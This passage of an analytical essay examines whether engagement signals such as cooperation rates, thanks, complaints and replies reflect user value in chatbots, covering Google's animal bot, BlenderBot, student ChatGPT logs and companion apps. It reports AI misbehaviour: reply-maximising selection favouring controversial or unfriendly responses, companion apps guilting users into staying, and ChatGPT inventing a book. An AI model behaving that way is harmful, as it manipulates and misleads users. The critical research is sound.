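Over the same number of conversations, the additional questions did better, at 65 per cent. But this count includes questions the bot could ask only because the conversation was still going, and people still talking on the tenth turn are probably more willing than most to say yes. The 37 per cent is therefore the better guide to whether the bot asked too often, although the 65 per cent better shows how its users spent the extra time.

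The estimate that users accepted 37 per cent of the additional questions changes fairly little if its assumptions are wrong. If the cooperation rate fell by 9.5 percentage points rather than by 9.5 per cent, it went from about 87 to about 78 per cent, and users accepted a third of the additional questions. If the rate counts ignored questions in its denominator, the starting figure of 89 per cent no longer follows. But the number of questions must still have risen by about 19 per cent, because acceptances rose by 8 per cent while the rate fell by 9.5 per cent. Even if users had accepted all of the old bot's questions, they would have accepted only about 41 per cent of the additional ones.

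### Thanks, complaints and longer conversations

The fall in complaints may not mean that the questions didn't annoy people. If explicit feedback is also a share of turns, longer conversations would lower the figure by themselves, because a user who says "stop" normally does so once, at the end. Suppose one conversation in 20 ends that way with either bot. If conversations with the new bot are 30 per cent longer, complaints per turn fall by 23 per cent, although just as many people have complained. The reported fall was 18 per cent, which would mean about 7 per cent more complaints per conversation than before.

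People also tend to say "thank you" once, near the end, so longer conversations should have reduced thanks per turn. Instead, thanks per turn rose by 32 per cent, and thanks per conversation by about 72 per cent. This is probably the best evidence in the live results that users liked the new bot more.

"Stop" and "no" may measure the same thing. When a bot ends its turn with "Do you want to hear more?", a bored user who would have interrupted the old bot with "stop" can wait for the question and politely say "no". The researchers would then count the same boredom as a refusal, which they treat as much less serious than a complaint.

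Cohen and Boutilier also report that the bot chose 31 per cent more fact-related content and, within conversations about facts, changed the focus in 60 per cent more turns. It drew on 26 per cent more content providers per conversation, which they present as better use of diverse content. But longer conversations give a bot more chances to use different providers, so the increase may be weak evidence that any given stretch of conversation was more varied.

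Planning ahead can make conversations shorter. *CollabLLM* (2025) trains language models to account for how a response will affect the later conversation, and tests them on tasks such as writing a document. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. People writing a document have more reason to finish quickly than people listening to animal noises, but a company that used length as its main metric could still have rejected a model that its users preferred.

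### Refusals as exploration

The researchers expected the refusals and didn't regard them as a failure. Cohen and Boutilier call them only "nominally" non-cooperative. They say the bot takes risks by proposing new directions, and a user who turns one down often keeps talking about animals. In one example, the user says "No" to an offer but later asks for a dog sound, and the bot adapts by offering more sounds and sound quizzes. In another, the bot opens with a quiz about sharks and moves on to sea lions, lions and cheetahs when the user isn't interested.

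An offer that everybody accepts gives the bot no information about the person it is talking to. Information theory measures information in bits, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit on average, when both answers are equally likely. An offer that 89 per cent of people accept gives about 0.5 bits, and one that 81 per cent accept gives about 0.7. A bot that is finding out what people like will therefore get some refusals, and one whose offers were never refused would probably be offering only the most popular animals.

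The bot can also use what it learns from a refusal, because its state includes the whole conversation. A "no" to sharks can change the score of every later candidate. But being able to use refusals doesn't mean the bot uses them usefully. A bot that changed the subject at random after every "no" would also produce conversations in which users refuse one animal and accept the next.

To tell the two apart, Google could have hidden refusals from the dialogue manager for a random group of users. If the bot learns from refusals, people who have said "no" once should accept its next offer more often if their refusal wasn't hidden. Comparing early offers with later ones wouldn't distinguish them, because users who dislike offers leave, which would raise the acceptance rate even if the bot had learned nothing.

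It would also help to know how the refusals were spread across conversations. If ten conversations contained ten refusals, each user might have refused once and then found something they liked, or one user might have refused ten times and the others not at all. The metric is the same in both cases, but only the first resembles exploration. The researchers also report that users often continued after a refusal, but not how often. This matters because if a refusal ends the conversation, the bot can't use what it learned from it.

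Even useful exploration can burden users more than it helps them. In *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) model systems that ask users for feedback either before or after showing results. In their models, how much a system should ask depends on how efficiently the answers improve its search results and how much effort they take from the user. They add that someone still has to measure those quantities before the models can make predictions about a particular system.

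The same reasoning can be applied to the animal bot in simplified form. Let g be what a user gains from accepting an extra offer, c the nuisance of having to refuse one, and i the benefit of that refusal to later turns. If 37 per cent of users accept, the extra offers are worthwhile on average when 0.37g is greater than 0.63(c − i). If a refusal does nothing to improve later turns, g must be at least about 1.7 times c. If the benefit to later turns is half the nuisance, g need only be about 0.85 times c. The offers could easily meet this condition when accepting brings a good sea lion fact and refusing takes a quick "no", but they might not on a speaker in a busy kitchen.

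Researchers who study clarifying questions, which an assistant asks to find out what a request means, have faced much the same trade-off. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes recent work that weighs the information a question is expected to provide against the mental effort of answering it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites findings that good clarifying questions encourage people to explore a subject in depth and that poor ones hinder their search. Clarifying questions can also raise people's trust and confidence in a system while making them work harder.

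According to *Conversational Information Seeking*, researchers have also used engagement with a clarifying question as a proxy for its quality, and found that more specific questions engage more people. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) counts a question as useful only if it leads to higher satisfaction, so whether the user accepts or refuses the question doesn't settle whether it was useful. This definition fits Cohen and Boutilier's defence, since they want credit for some questions that got a "no", but it requires asking users how satisfied they were.

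Clarifying questions help users get something they already want, which the animal bot's offers mostly did not do. A user who asks for a flight to Birmingham, for example, has to say which Birmingham sooner or later. But a user who asks how a lion sounds has what they asked for once they hear the roar. "Do you want to hear more?" starts a new exchange, which benefits the user only if they like what follows.

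### Choosing one model from eight

The ranking of the eight models depended on the metric. Compared with the existing bot, the deployed model, SAQL-RNN, got 8 per cent more cooperative responses and 32 per cent more positive feedback. SAQL-Reg-RNN, a close relative, got 20 per cent fewer cooperative responses but 42 per cent more positive feedback. Both metrics are supposed to show whether people enjoy the conversation, so either at least one ranks these two models wrongly or they measure different parts of that enjoyment.

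One possible reason is that the number of cooperative responses depends on how often a bot asks. A bot that asks ten questions and has nine accepted gets nearly twice as many cooperative responses as one that asks five and has all five accepted. SAQL-Reg-RNN's 20 per cent fall might mean that people disliked its questions, or only that it asked fewer of them and gave people more of what they had requested. The cooperation rate separates these two cases, but a bot could score 100 per cent by asking a single question that nobody would refuse.

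Selecting the best-scoring model also inflates its measured result. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses experiments in which a company deploys whichever version did best. That version won partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky in the sample, so its result overstates how well it will do later. If eight models were equally good and their measurements had equally large random errors, the top scorer would on average appear about 1.4 standard errors better than it was. With a standard error of 3 per cent, luck alone would add about 4 per cent.

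Berman and colleagues find that choosing the version with the highest raw result is still sensible, even though that result is a poor forecast. A company can correct the forecast by retesting the winner on new users. Google could use such a test to check whether luck had inflated its figure of 8 per cent more cooperative responses. But a retest would not reveal whether a model won because its questions were hard to refuse rather than because users valued them, since new users would find them just as hard to refuse.

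The gap between engagement metrics and user value can do only limited damage when the metrics are used to compare eight models. The researchers had designed all eight, and none had learned from live users' responses, so the comparison could only favour tricks the models had already learned from raters' scores.

### Why raters preferred a different model

Google also had raters assess each model in 200 dialogues. The raters' ranking of the models was nearly the reverse of their ranking with real users. SAQL-RNN, the model Google deployed, got the lowest average score, 5.17, and the model that did worst with real users got the highest, 6.53.

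Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 1.36. The researchers report a plus-or-minus value beside each average. If these values are standard deviations, which measure how much single dialogues vary, the gap is about seven standard errors, and chance almost never produces a difference that large. If they are standard errors, chance could easily produce the gap, but single dialogues would then have to vary by more than 20 points around averages of 5 or 6, which is hard to believe.

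Raters often disagree with users about individual conversations. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compares experts' and users' ratings of the same conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which universities build chatbots for Alexa users. Agreement between the two groups was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts gave low ratings to 56 per cent of the conversations, and the users gave them to 40 per cent.

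Raters can disagree about individual conversations and still agree on which chatbot is better. For *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), Finch, Finch and Choi had students, paid crowd workers and chatbot developers rate conversations with four chatbots. The groups seldom agreed closely on a given conversation. But on a scale of 1 to 5, they usually found similar differences between bots, within about 0.2 standard deviations, except that the developers found larger differences. Finch and colleagues also cite a study of 15 Alexa Prize bots in which average ratings from users and from Amazon employees correlated at 0.93.

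On the same reading of the plus-or-minus values, Google's raters scored SAQL-RNN about 0.7 standard deviations below the other model, yet live users talked to it for longer. This disagreement is much larger than the usual difference between groups of people, but the comparison isn't quite like for like, because the earlier studies compared one group's ratings with another's, while Google compared ratings with behaviour. Live users might also have given SAQL-RNN a low rating, if asked, and still have talked to it for longer.

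The training method is one possible explanation. SAQL-RNN learned to maximise a return over the whole conversation, so it would give a weaker reply if that led to enough more or better ones later. If the raters' figures are averages per turn, a conversation at 5.17 has to be only 26 per cent longer than one at 6.53 to reach the same total, ignoring the discount. The model could then have done what it was trained to do and still had the lowest average. This doesn't settle whether people were better off, because a bot that prolongs conversations for their own sake would also be likely to produce a longer series of slightly worse replies.

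Another possibility is that the model's estimates were wrong. It learned from conversations in which a different manager had chosen the utterances, so it had few examples of choices that the earlier manager rarely made. A model trained this way can favour an option because it has overestimated its value, and the error goes uncorrected until real people hear the result. That would explain the low scores from raters, but not the 32 per cent rise in thanks from live users.

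The two groups also behaved differently in conversation. *What is wrong with you?* (2022), a study of an Alexa Prize chatbot, describes paid testers as much more proactive than real users, because their job is to probe the system. A tester who arrives with questions doesn't need a bot to keep proposing the next subject and may find it pushy, but someone at home who has run out of questions about lions may welcome the suggestions. Many people who ask a speaker what a lion sounds like are presumably children, or adults entertaining them, and they may enjoy a quiz that would bore a rater.

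Google was right to go with its live users if this last explanation is correct, but not if the one about prolonging conversations is. The published metrics are consistent with both. Cohen and colleagues report no survey of live users, though a short one could have helped to decide between the two explanations. Voice assistants can run such surveys. In the study of the Alexa Prize chatbot, users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Such a rating would still measure momentary approval, but it would come from the people the bot was for, including some who said neither "thank you" nor "stop".

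## Studies that checked logged signals against human judgement

Google's researchers reported no survey of the animal bot's users, but other researchers have measured how well signals from an assistant's logs agree with people's judgements of the same messages or conversations. Sometimes the users gave these judgements, but more often paid annotators or the researchers did.

### Staying with a song and staying in a conversation

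Muralidharan, Kao and colleagues at Apple (2019), in *Leveraging User Engagement Signals For Entity Labeling in a Virtual Assistant*, used the time a song played to teach an assistant to interpret requests for music. "Play play that song train" is hard to interpret because "Play That Song" is a song by a band called Train. Labelling such requests by hand is slow, and an annotator may not know that a band is called The The, but the person who made the request does know and will usually switch off the wrong song. The researchers therefore took more than 30 seconds of listening as a sign that the assistant had found the right song, and used the song's title and artist to label the words of the request.

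The researchers chose 30 seconds by asking annotators to grade whether requests had succeeded and comparing the grades with how long the songs had played. The annotators graded "the vast majority" of songs that played for longer than that as successes. The researchers don't report the exact share or how many requests the annotators graded.

We can't infer much about short plays from a high success rate among long ones. Suppose the annotators had graded 100 requests as successes and 20 as failures, and that 60 of the successes and 3 of the failures had played for more than 30 seconds. About 95 per cent of the long plays would be successes, but so would 70 per cent of the short ones. The researchers therefore required stronger evidence of failure. The user had to abandon the song for a different one, or search by hand for a song that the assistant claimed it couldn't find. Some people switch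 because they change their minds, but the researchers found that most switches to a related song followed a real failure.

The annotators judged only whether the assistant had done what the user asked, not whether the user was glad of it. Listening to a song is good evidence that the assistant did what was asked, because the song is what the user wanted. But a user who keeps talking to an assistant may be enjoying what they asked for or still trying to get it.

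Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tested whether people liked the longer conversations. They put a collection of chatbots online, where people could chat about anything and use buttons to vote replies up or down. This produced about 46,000 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The researchers then calculated 30 signals that they hoped to use as rewards in training. Some described the bot, such as whether it asked questions, and some described the user, such as laughter and positive sentiment. Others measured how similar the two sides' words were.

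The researchers compared 30 candidate signals across replies with positive, negative and neutral votes, and kept the eight that matched the votes best. These included laughter and positive sentiment, but not conversation length, which was no higher for upvoted replies. With 30 candidates tested on the same votes, one or two would probably pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance, even if none were related to the votes.

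Users can also be unhappier in longer conversations. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google software developers who used Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside the company's own programming software. Conversations in which the developers sounded negative averaged about ten user turns, compared with about six for positive conversations and about four for neutral ones.

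If every reply came in time, the follow-up rate would be highest for negative conversations, at 90 per cent, followed by positive ones at 83 per cent and neutral ones at 75 per cent. Part of the difference in length may be due to chance, since a long conversation contains more messages that could sound annoyed. But developers who still lack working code also have a good reason to keep writing.

### Detecting approval and complaint in users' words

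Nam and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate the sentiment of every message after the first in a conversation, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They reasoned that such a message usually both reacts to the last answer and makes a new request. The model tended to misclassify pasted error reports as angry, so the researchers had it extract the words the developer had written and judge those separately.

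Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages. The model detected sentiment in about 8 per cent of them (7 per cent negative, 1 per cent positive). The developers could also give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6 per cent. The model therefore detected sentiment in more than 13 times as many turns as the developers rated.

To check the model's accuracy, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 50 messages from each category. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences, the model's labels matched theirs in 75 per cent of cases. The match was 85 per cent for negative messages, 75 for neutral and 69 for positive.

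The figure for neutral messages matters because the model labelled most messages neutral. If the researchers sampled by the model's labels, as their description suggests, about a quarter of the messages labelled neutral expressed approval or annoyance. The model labelled about 27,000 messages neutral, so it would have missed nearly 7,000 that expressed sentiment, while correctly identifying about 2,400. The sample was small, so the true error rate could be quite different, but even at half that rate the model would have missed more of these messages than it found.

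The researchers also compared the model's labels with the developers' own thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral label. The two were related, and the published test result implies a correlation of about 0.5. This comparison is more relevant because a rating is the developer's own verdict, whereas the researchers who labelled messages were judging how a developer sounded. Neither judgement establishes whether the code was good. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. They recommend the method mainly for finding conversations worth reading.

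Liu and colleagues looked for a wider range of feedback in WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS. Besides praise, they counted messages that rephrased a request, pointed out an error, supplied a correction or asked for something the answer had left out. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labelled roughly 54 of these conversations independently, and their agreement was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind. More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, but very little of it was praise.

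GPT-4o-mini was much worse at finding this feedback. When Liu and colleagues gave it whole conversations, it found 36 per cent of the turns with feedback, and 61 per cent of the turns it picked out contained any. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash, but people who have read the same instructions still disagree about some messages, which limits how well any model can match them.

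In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) introduced SPUR, a method meant to make the judgement depend less on a model's general sense of tone. They prompt a language model to turn example conversations labelled satisfied or dissatisfied into written criteria (rubrics), then use the rubrics to score new conversations.

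*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a scoring prompt in this style, with one list of criteria for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction. The model must list the criteria the conversation meets, choose a label, state its confidence and give a short reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to produce a single score between −100 and 100 by subtracting the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score.

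Lin and colleagues found SPUR more accurate than methods that rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text. SPUR also lets a reader see why a conversation got its score. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on three other sets of dialogues, where it did less well, scoring between 32 and 67 out of 100 on the various measures. The test wasn't entirely fair, because those dialogues could also be labelled neutral and SPUR recognises only satisfaction and dissatisfaction. The researchers had to treat a middle band of its scores as neutral, which may account for some of the errors.

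Whoever labels the examples decides what the rubrics reward. If conversations that contain thanks are usually labelled "satisfied", gratitude will probably become a criterion. A user who politely leaves with a wrong answer would then raise the score, while one who silently leaves with a right answer would not. High agreement with the labels can't reveal this problem if the labels have it too.

### Thanks at the end and frustration along the way

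Users can thank an assistant to end a conversation as well as to express approval of it. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They report that messages of gratitude "often appear at the close of a successful exchange". They based this on reading and classifying the messages, and did not ask the students how satisfied they were.

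Such messages were rare, with "thanks" or "thank you" appearing in 31 and "wrong" in 80. Politeness was also an unreliable sign of success, because students often became more polite after ChatGPT made a mistake. In one exchange, ChatGPT said three of four statements were true, then gave the total as two. The student pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised and corrected the number, and the student wrote "okay thank you". A system that counts thanks would record this exchange as a success, even though the student had caught the error.

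A conversation can go wrong without the user complaining. ChatGPT recommended a novel that didn't exist to a student looking for recent young-adult fiction, and gave it a plot and a publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left without complaining.

A user who gets what they need and says so can have a lower follow-up rate, the share of the assistant's turns that the user responds to, than one who struggles. Suppose someone asks a question, gets a good answer and writes "thanks", and the assistant replies "you're welcome". The user has responded to one of the assistant's two turns, a rate of 50 per cent. Another user asks the same question four times in different words, gets four poor answers and gives up. They have responded to three of four turns, a rate of 75 per cent. If a better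 assistant turned the second kind of conversation into the first, users would say thanks more often and the follow-up rate would fall.

The two signals don't always conflict. With Google's animal bot, thanks and conversation length rose together. A user who says thanks also adds a turn, which raises the follow-up rate compared with leaving in silence. The signals are most likely to conflict when people have a specific need, as students and programmers usually do.

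In *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (2025), Ammari, Chen and colleagues also used the same 36 histories to predict how many interactions each student would have the following week, based on that week's counts of 42 kinds of message. The table gives the difference in the following week's interactions associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each count, with the other counts held constant.

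| Kind of message | Difference in next week's interactions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologises for an error | +30.75 |
| Student asks for help applying a theory | +17.52 |
| Student asks for edits to a piece of writing | +9.15 |
| ChatGPT gives a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 |
| Student asks for a follow-up or clarification | −10.00 |
| Student expresses frustration | −11.93 |
| ChatGPT states that it can't do something | −12.03 |
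| Student corrects or rephrases a request | −12.62 |

All eight estimates are statistically significant. The researchers don't list thanks among the significant predictors, so the logs don't show whether students who thanked ChatGPT used it more afterwards. More follow-up requests in one week went with less use in the next, which complicates treating follow-ups as a sign of engagement.

These figures are easy to over-interpret. A student with an assignment due on Friday may get frustrated with ChatGPT that week and have little to ask it the next, however well it performed. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out such causes. GPT-4o also did most of the labelling. Its labels agreed well with people's on the five broad categories of message, with kappas from 0.75 to 0.91, but the researchers don't give separate agreement figures for frustration or thanks.

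Frustration predicted lower use the following week, which doesn't mean that students left for good. In a second model, Ammari and colleagues estimated how long it took students to reach their last recorded message. Frustration was not a significant predictor in that model, and wrong answers went with longer use. The hazard ratio for wrong answers was 0.01, meaning a 99 per cent lower risk of stopping at any given time. An effect that large is hard to believe, and with 23 predictors for 36 students, the model could fit many chance patterns. The histories also ended when the students donated them, so a student who used ChatGPT every day afterwards would still count as having stopped.

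Nam and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Google developers, averaging each developer's sentiment over four weeks and checking whether that person used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who came back. Developers may return to an assistant that annoys them if it saves them time, and may stop using one they like when a project ends.

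### Who gives feedback

People differ in how readily they say what they think of an answer. In Nam and colleagues' data, only about 120 of some 6,300 conversations included a thumbs rating. Jaques and colleagues encouraged people to vote on replies and still got too few votes to train a bot effectively. Only seven of the 36 students sent messages questioning ChatGPT's reliability, such as "are you sure". Nam and colleagues note that a developer's tone also depends on personality and stress, which have nothing to do with the answer.

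Users praise different things depending on why they are using an assistant. LMSYS comes from a site where people test and compare models, while WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access in exchange for their logs. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests in both. Requests that led to praise had the highest average quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS, where many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. In both collections, requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than others. The researchers found most of this praise with their unreliable automatic method, but they also read examples and saw users thanking models for not refusing improper requests.

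A change can help most users and still lower the number of thanks if it makes things worse for the users who say thanks most often. Suppose effusive users have 20 of every 100 conversations and say thanks after half of the good ones. Terse users have the other 80 and say thanks after one good conversation in 20. Nobody says thanks after a bad conversation.

| | Effusive users | Terse users | Everyone |
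|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Good conversations before the change | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Thanks before the change | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Good conversations after the change | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| Thanks after the change | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Good conversations rise from 50 to 66, but thanks fall from seven to six, because one good conversation with an effusive user adds as much to the count of thanks as ten with terse users. An A/B test would not correct this, because it would put similar shares of effusive and terse users in each version and accurately show that the new one got fewer thanks.

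A company could instead compare each person with their own habits, so that a "thank you" from someone who rarely says it counts for more. That would reduce the imbalance but still leave out everyone who never thanks, rates or complains. Companies can only learn what those people think by asking them, and many will probably ignore a survey too.

### What happened when researchers trained on the signals

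All these studies used existing messages or conversations. They show whether a signal correlates with human judgement while the assistant stays unchanged, and medical researchers learned not to rely on that kind of correlation alone. Jaques and colleagues used replies from a large collection of bots, but they compared liked replies with disliked ones and didn't check whether the bots that drew more laughter were better.

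In the students' logs, apologies were the strongest predictor of more use, so a company that treated this association as advice might train its assistant to apologise more. But in one debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns and never produced working code. Ammari and colleagues warn that their count combines apologies with and without a correction, and that the number of apologies is a poor target for designers.

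Jaques and colleagues then trained new bots to maximise a combination of the signals that had matched users' votes, using reinforcement learning on the conversations they had already collected. Eighty paid raters talked to the bots for at least six turns each and scored them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including overall quality, fluency and empathy.

The table compares the starting bot with two bots trained with variants of the researchers' method. The figures for users' positive responses and votes are in standard deviations from an average, so a negative number is below average.

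| Bot | Users' positive responses | Votes | Overall quality (1 to 7) | Sum of five ratings (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the signals | −0.04 | 0.27 | 2.65 | 16.03 |
| Trained, first variant | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.23 | 12.18 |
| Trained, second variant | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.98 | 11.30 |

Training increased positive responses, but votes and ratings fell. The differences in the sum of the ratings exceed the margin of error, while those in overall quality do not. In the original check, positive responses had been associated with upvotes, yet the bot that got the most positive responses got the fewest votes of the three.

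The signals may be only part of the problem. The trained bots repeated themselves more, and the researchers suspect that too little data led them to fall back on a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. A cruder training method produced worse results. One of its bots, rewarded for asking questions, produced little but strings of questions, such as "you want to talk to me?" These models were small by today's standards, and a current assistant would be much more fluent, but it could still learn to ask too many questions.

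The researchers also trained bots on one signal at a time. They concluded that training on users' positive sentiment gave the highest quality, at 2.60, compared with 2.53 for training on votes. That difference is small given the margin of error of about 0.5 on each score, and neither bot scored above the 2.65 of the bot before training. The bot trained on votes didn't attract unusually many votes either.

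Liu and colleagues also got mixed results from training. They first used a standard method that trains a model to give more responses like those that got positive feedback and fewer like those that got negative feedback. Vicuna, a small open model, scored about the same on a benchmark of short questions. On a benchmark of longer and harder questions, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS, and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Another small model, Mistral, mostly improved.

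The researchers then tried using the content of the complaints in training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers that had drawn complaints, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone, and the researchers trained the small models on the rewritten answers. Vicuna scored 6.68 on the short questions when GPT-4o-mini could see the LMSYS complaints and 6.53 without them. On the harder questions, it scored 24.5 with the complaints and 28.7 without them.

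Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions contain clearer instructions. A user who complains has often left something out of the request, so a model trained on complaints may learn to guess at unstated wishes and follow explicit instructions less closely. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, so even the improvements don't show that the model would have served users better.

Apple's researchers had more success. After they trained their system on requests labelled from users' listening, it identified songs and artists more accurately in requests labelled by hand. It also gave users better results in the live assistant. These results show that the system understood requests better, which is only part of user value. The study didn't test whether longer listening makes people better off, because the researchers never trained the system to lengthen it. They used the 30 seconds to find out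 which song a person had meant, then trained the system to recognise that song in the request, so the training didn't reward playing something harder to switch off.

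## Chatbots trained to get a reply: BlenderBot and Chai

Jaques and colleagues trained their bots on a combination of signals that had matched users' votes. In 2023, two other teams reported a simpler approach with chatbots that many people were already using. They selected responses that were likely to get a reply. The chatbot, which neither team altered, produced several candidate responses, a second model scored them, and the system picked the highest-scoring one. One team examined what the selected responses were like, while the other measured how long live users stayed and whether they came back.

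### How the user's next turn became a label

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues from Meta and New York University used people's conversations with BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. The data ran from August 2022 to January 2023 and contained 3.1 million turns each from the bot and its users. The researchers labelled each bot turn good or bad according to what the user did next.

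| Signal | The bot's turn counts as good if |
|---|---|
| Replied | the user says anything more |
| Length | the user's next turn has at least 20 words (or, in another version, at least 5) |
| Sentiment | the next turn has at least 5 words and a language model rates it positive (or, in another version, positive or neutral) |
| Joy | the next turn has at least 5 words and a model that detects emotions rates it joyful |

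Suppose a user says they are tired of their job, and the bot answers that people who complain about work are lazy. The user writes back, "What is wrong with you? I work sixty hours a week and my manager still wants more from me every weekend." That reply has 21 words, so the bot's insult counts as good by "replied" and by both versions of length, but it counts as bad by sentiment and joy.

For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's turn. They had BlenderBot generate 20 candidate responses and kept the one the classifier scored highest. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad turns, where guessing would be right half the time, the "replied" classifier was right 68 per cent of the time and the 20-word classifier 76 per cent. The researchers also tried to predict how much more the user would say over the rest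 of the conversation, but gave up because accuracy stayed below 60 per cent.

### What the selected responses were like

Crowdworkers compared each selected response with BlenderBot's ordinary one and chose the better response or called a tie. Five people judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. The instructions described a good response as sensible, engaging and friendly. In the table, preference is the percentage of comparisons that the selected response won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns give the share of responses with each property.

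| Response chosen for | Preference (points) | Seeks information | Off-topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest probability | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Length (20 words) | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive sentiment | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
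| Joy | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing responses likely to get a reply did not improve preference, and it raised the share of controversial responses from 17 to 24.5 per cent. Choosing responses for joy improved preference by 9.5 points and lowered the controversial share from 17 to 8.5 per cent.

The "highest probability" row serves as a control, in which the researchers picked whichever of the 20 candidates BlenderBot gave the highest probability, without using any signal from users. Information-seeking responses, which are mostly questions, still rose by about 10 points. Most of the 15-point rise with "replied" may therefore have come from selecting among 20 candidates rather than from the "replied" signal. Selection alone can't explain the rise in controversy, because the most probable responses were no more controversial than ordinary ones.

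The researchers don't report significance tests for these properties, and each share comes from only 200 responses. The rise from 17 to 24.5 per cent is a little under two standard errors, and the rise in unfriendliness with "replied" is only about one, so either could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between "replied" and joy, 24.5 against 8.5 per cent, which is more than four standard errors.

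The preference figures are also uncertain. The result for "replied" comes from 100 comparisons, and the selected responses won 32 and lost 33. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The researchers collected another 100 comparisons only for signals that looked promising after the first 100, which slightly favours those signals because some will have looked promising by luck. Responses selected using the joy signal won 73 comparisons and lost 54. Pang and colleagues report this as significant at the 5 per cent level, but a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09.

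Choosing responses to get long replies did not clearly make BlenderBot worse. Crowdworkers most liked the responses chosen to get at least 20 words back, which were no more controversial than BlenderBot's ordinary responses, though possibly less friendly. Writing 20 words takes some effort, whereas even "ok" counts as a reply.

The language model GPT-3.5 labelled the responses for controversy and the other properties. The researchers had first tried it on the preference comparisons, but it agreed with their own judgements only 64.5 per cent of the time, so they turned to crowdworkers, who agreed 86 per cent of the time. They report that the model's property labels matched human labels more than 90 per cent of the time, in checks on 50 examples. This is weaker evidence for the rarer properties, because if 9 per cent of responses are unfriendly, a labeller that always answered "no" would be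 right 91 per cent of the time. The check is more convincing for controversy, where always answering "no" would score about 83 per cent. Random labelling errors would also tend to shrink the gap between "replied" and joy rather than create it.

Training a bot to elicit joy also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues warn that a bot with fewer controversial messages may avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or misfortune. If a user describes a bereavement and the bot responds well, the user's next message will probably still be sad, so the joy label will mark the response as bad.

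### Whether provoking people gets replies

Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" classifier chose controversial responses "possibly to provoke the user into responding one more time", and unfriendly ones because some people are too annoyed not to answer. They did not test either idea. No user saw the selected responses, so it isn't known whether they would have got more replies than the ordinary ones.

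BlenderBot's ordinary responses already had an average classifier score of 0.957, which left little room for improvement. The selected responses averaged 0.999. If those scores are roughly the chances of a reply, nearly every ordinary response would have got one anyway, and the classifier chose between candidates based on tiny differences that it may not have measured accurately.

The classifier could also have learned to favour controversy even if controversy does not cause replies. Conversations about politics may last longer because the people in them came to argue. Political responses would then resemble those that usually got replies in the data, so the classifier would score them highly even when the user wanted to talk about something else.

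Controversy had only a mild effect on the classifier's scores. If 17 per cent of candidates were controversial and they occurred independently, a set of 20 would contain at least one about 98 per cent of the time. A classifier that always chose a controversial candidate when one was available would have done so in nearly every conversation, but this one did so in about a quarter.

Companion apps provide better evidence that annoyance can keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with six apps, including Chai, and say goodbye after four exchanges. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with an emotional appeal to stay, such as "You're leaving already?", or with a hook, such as the offer of a selfie.

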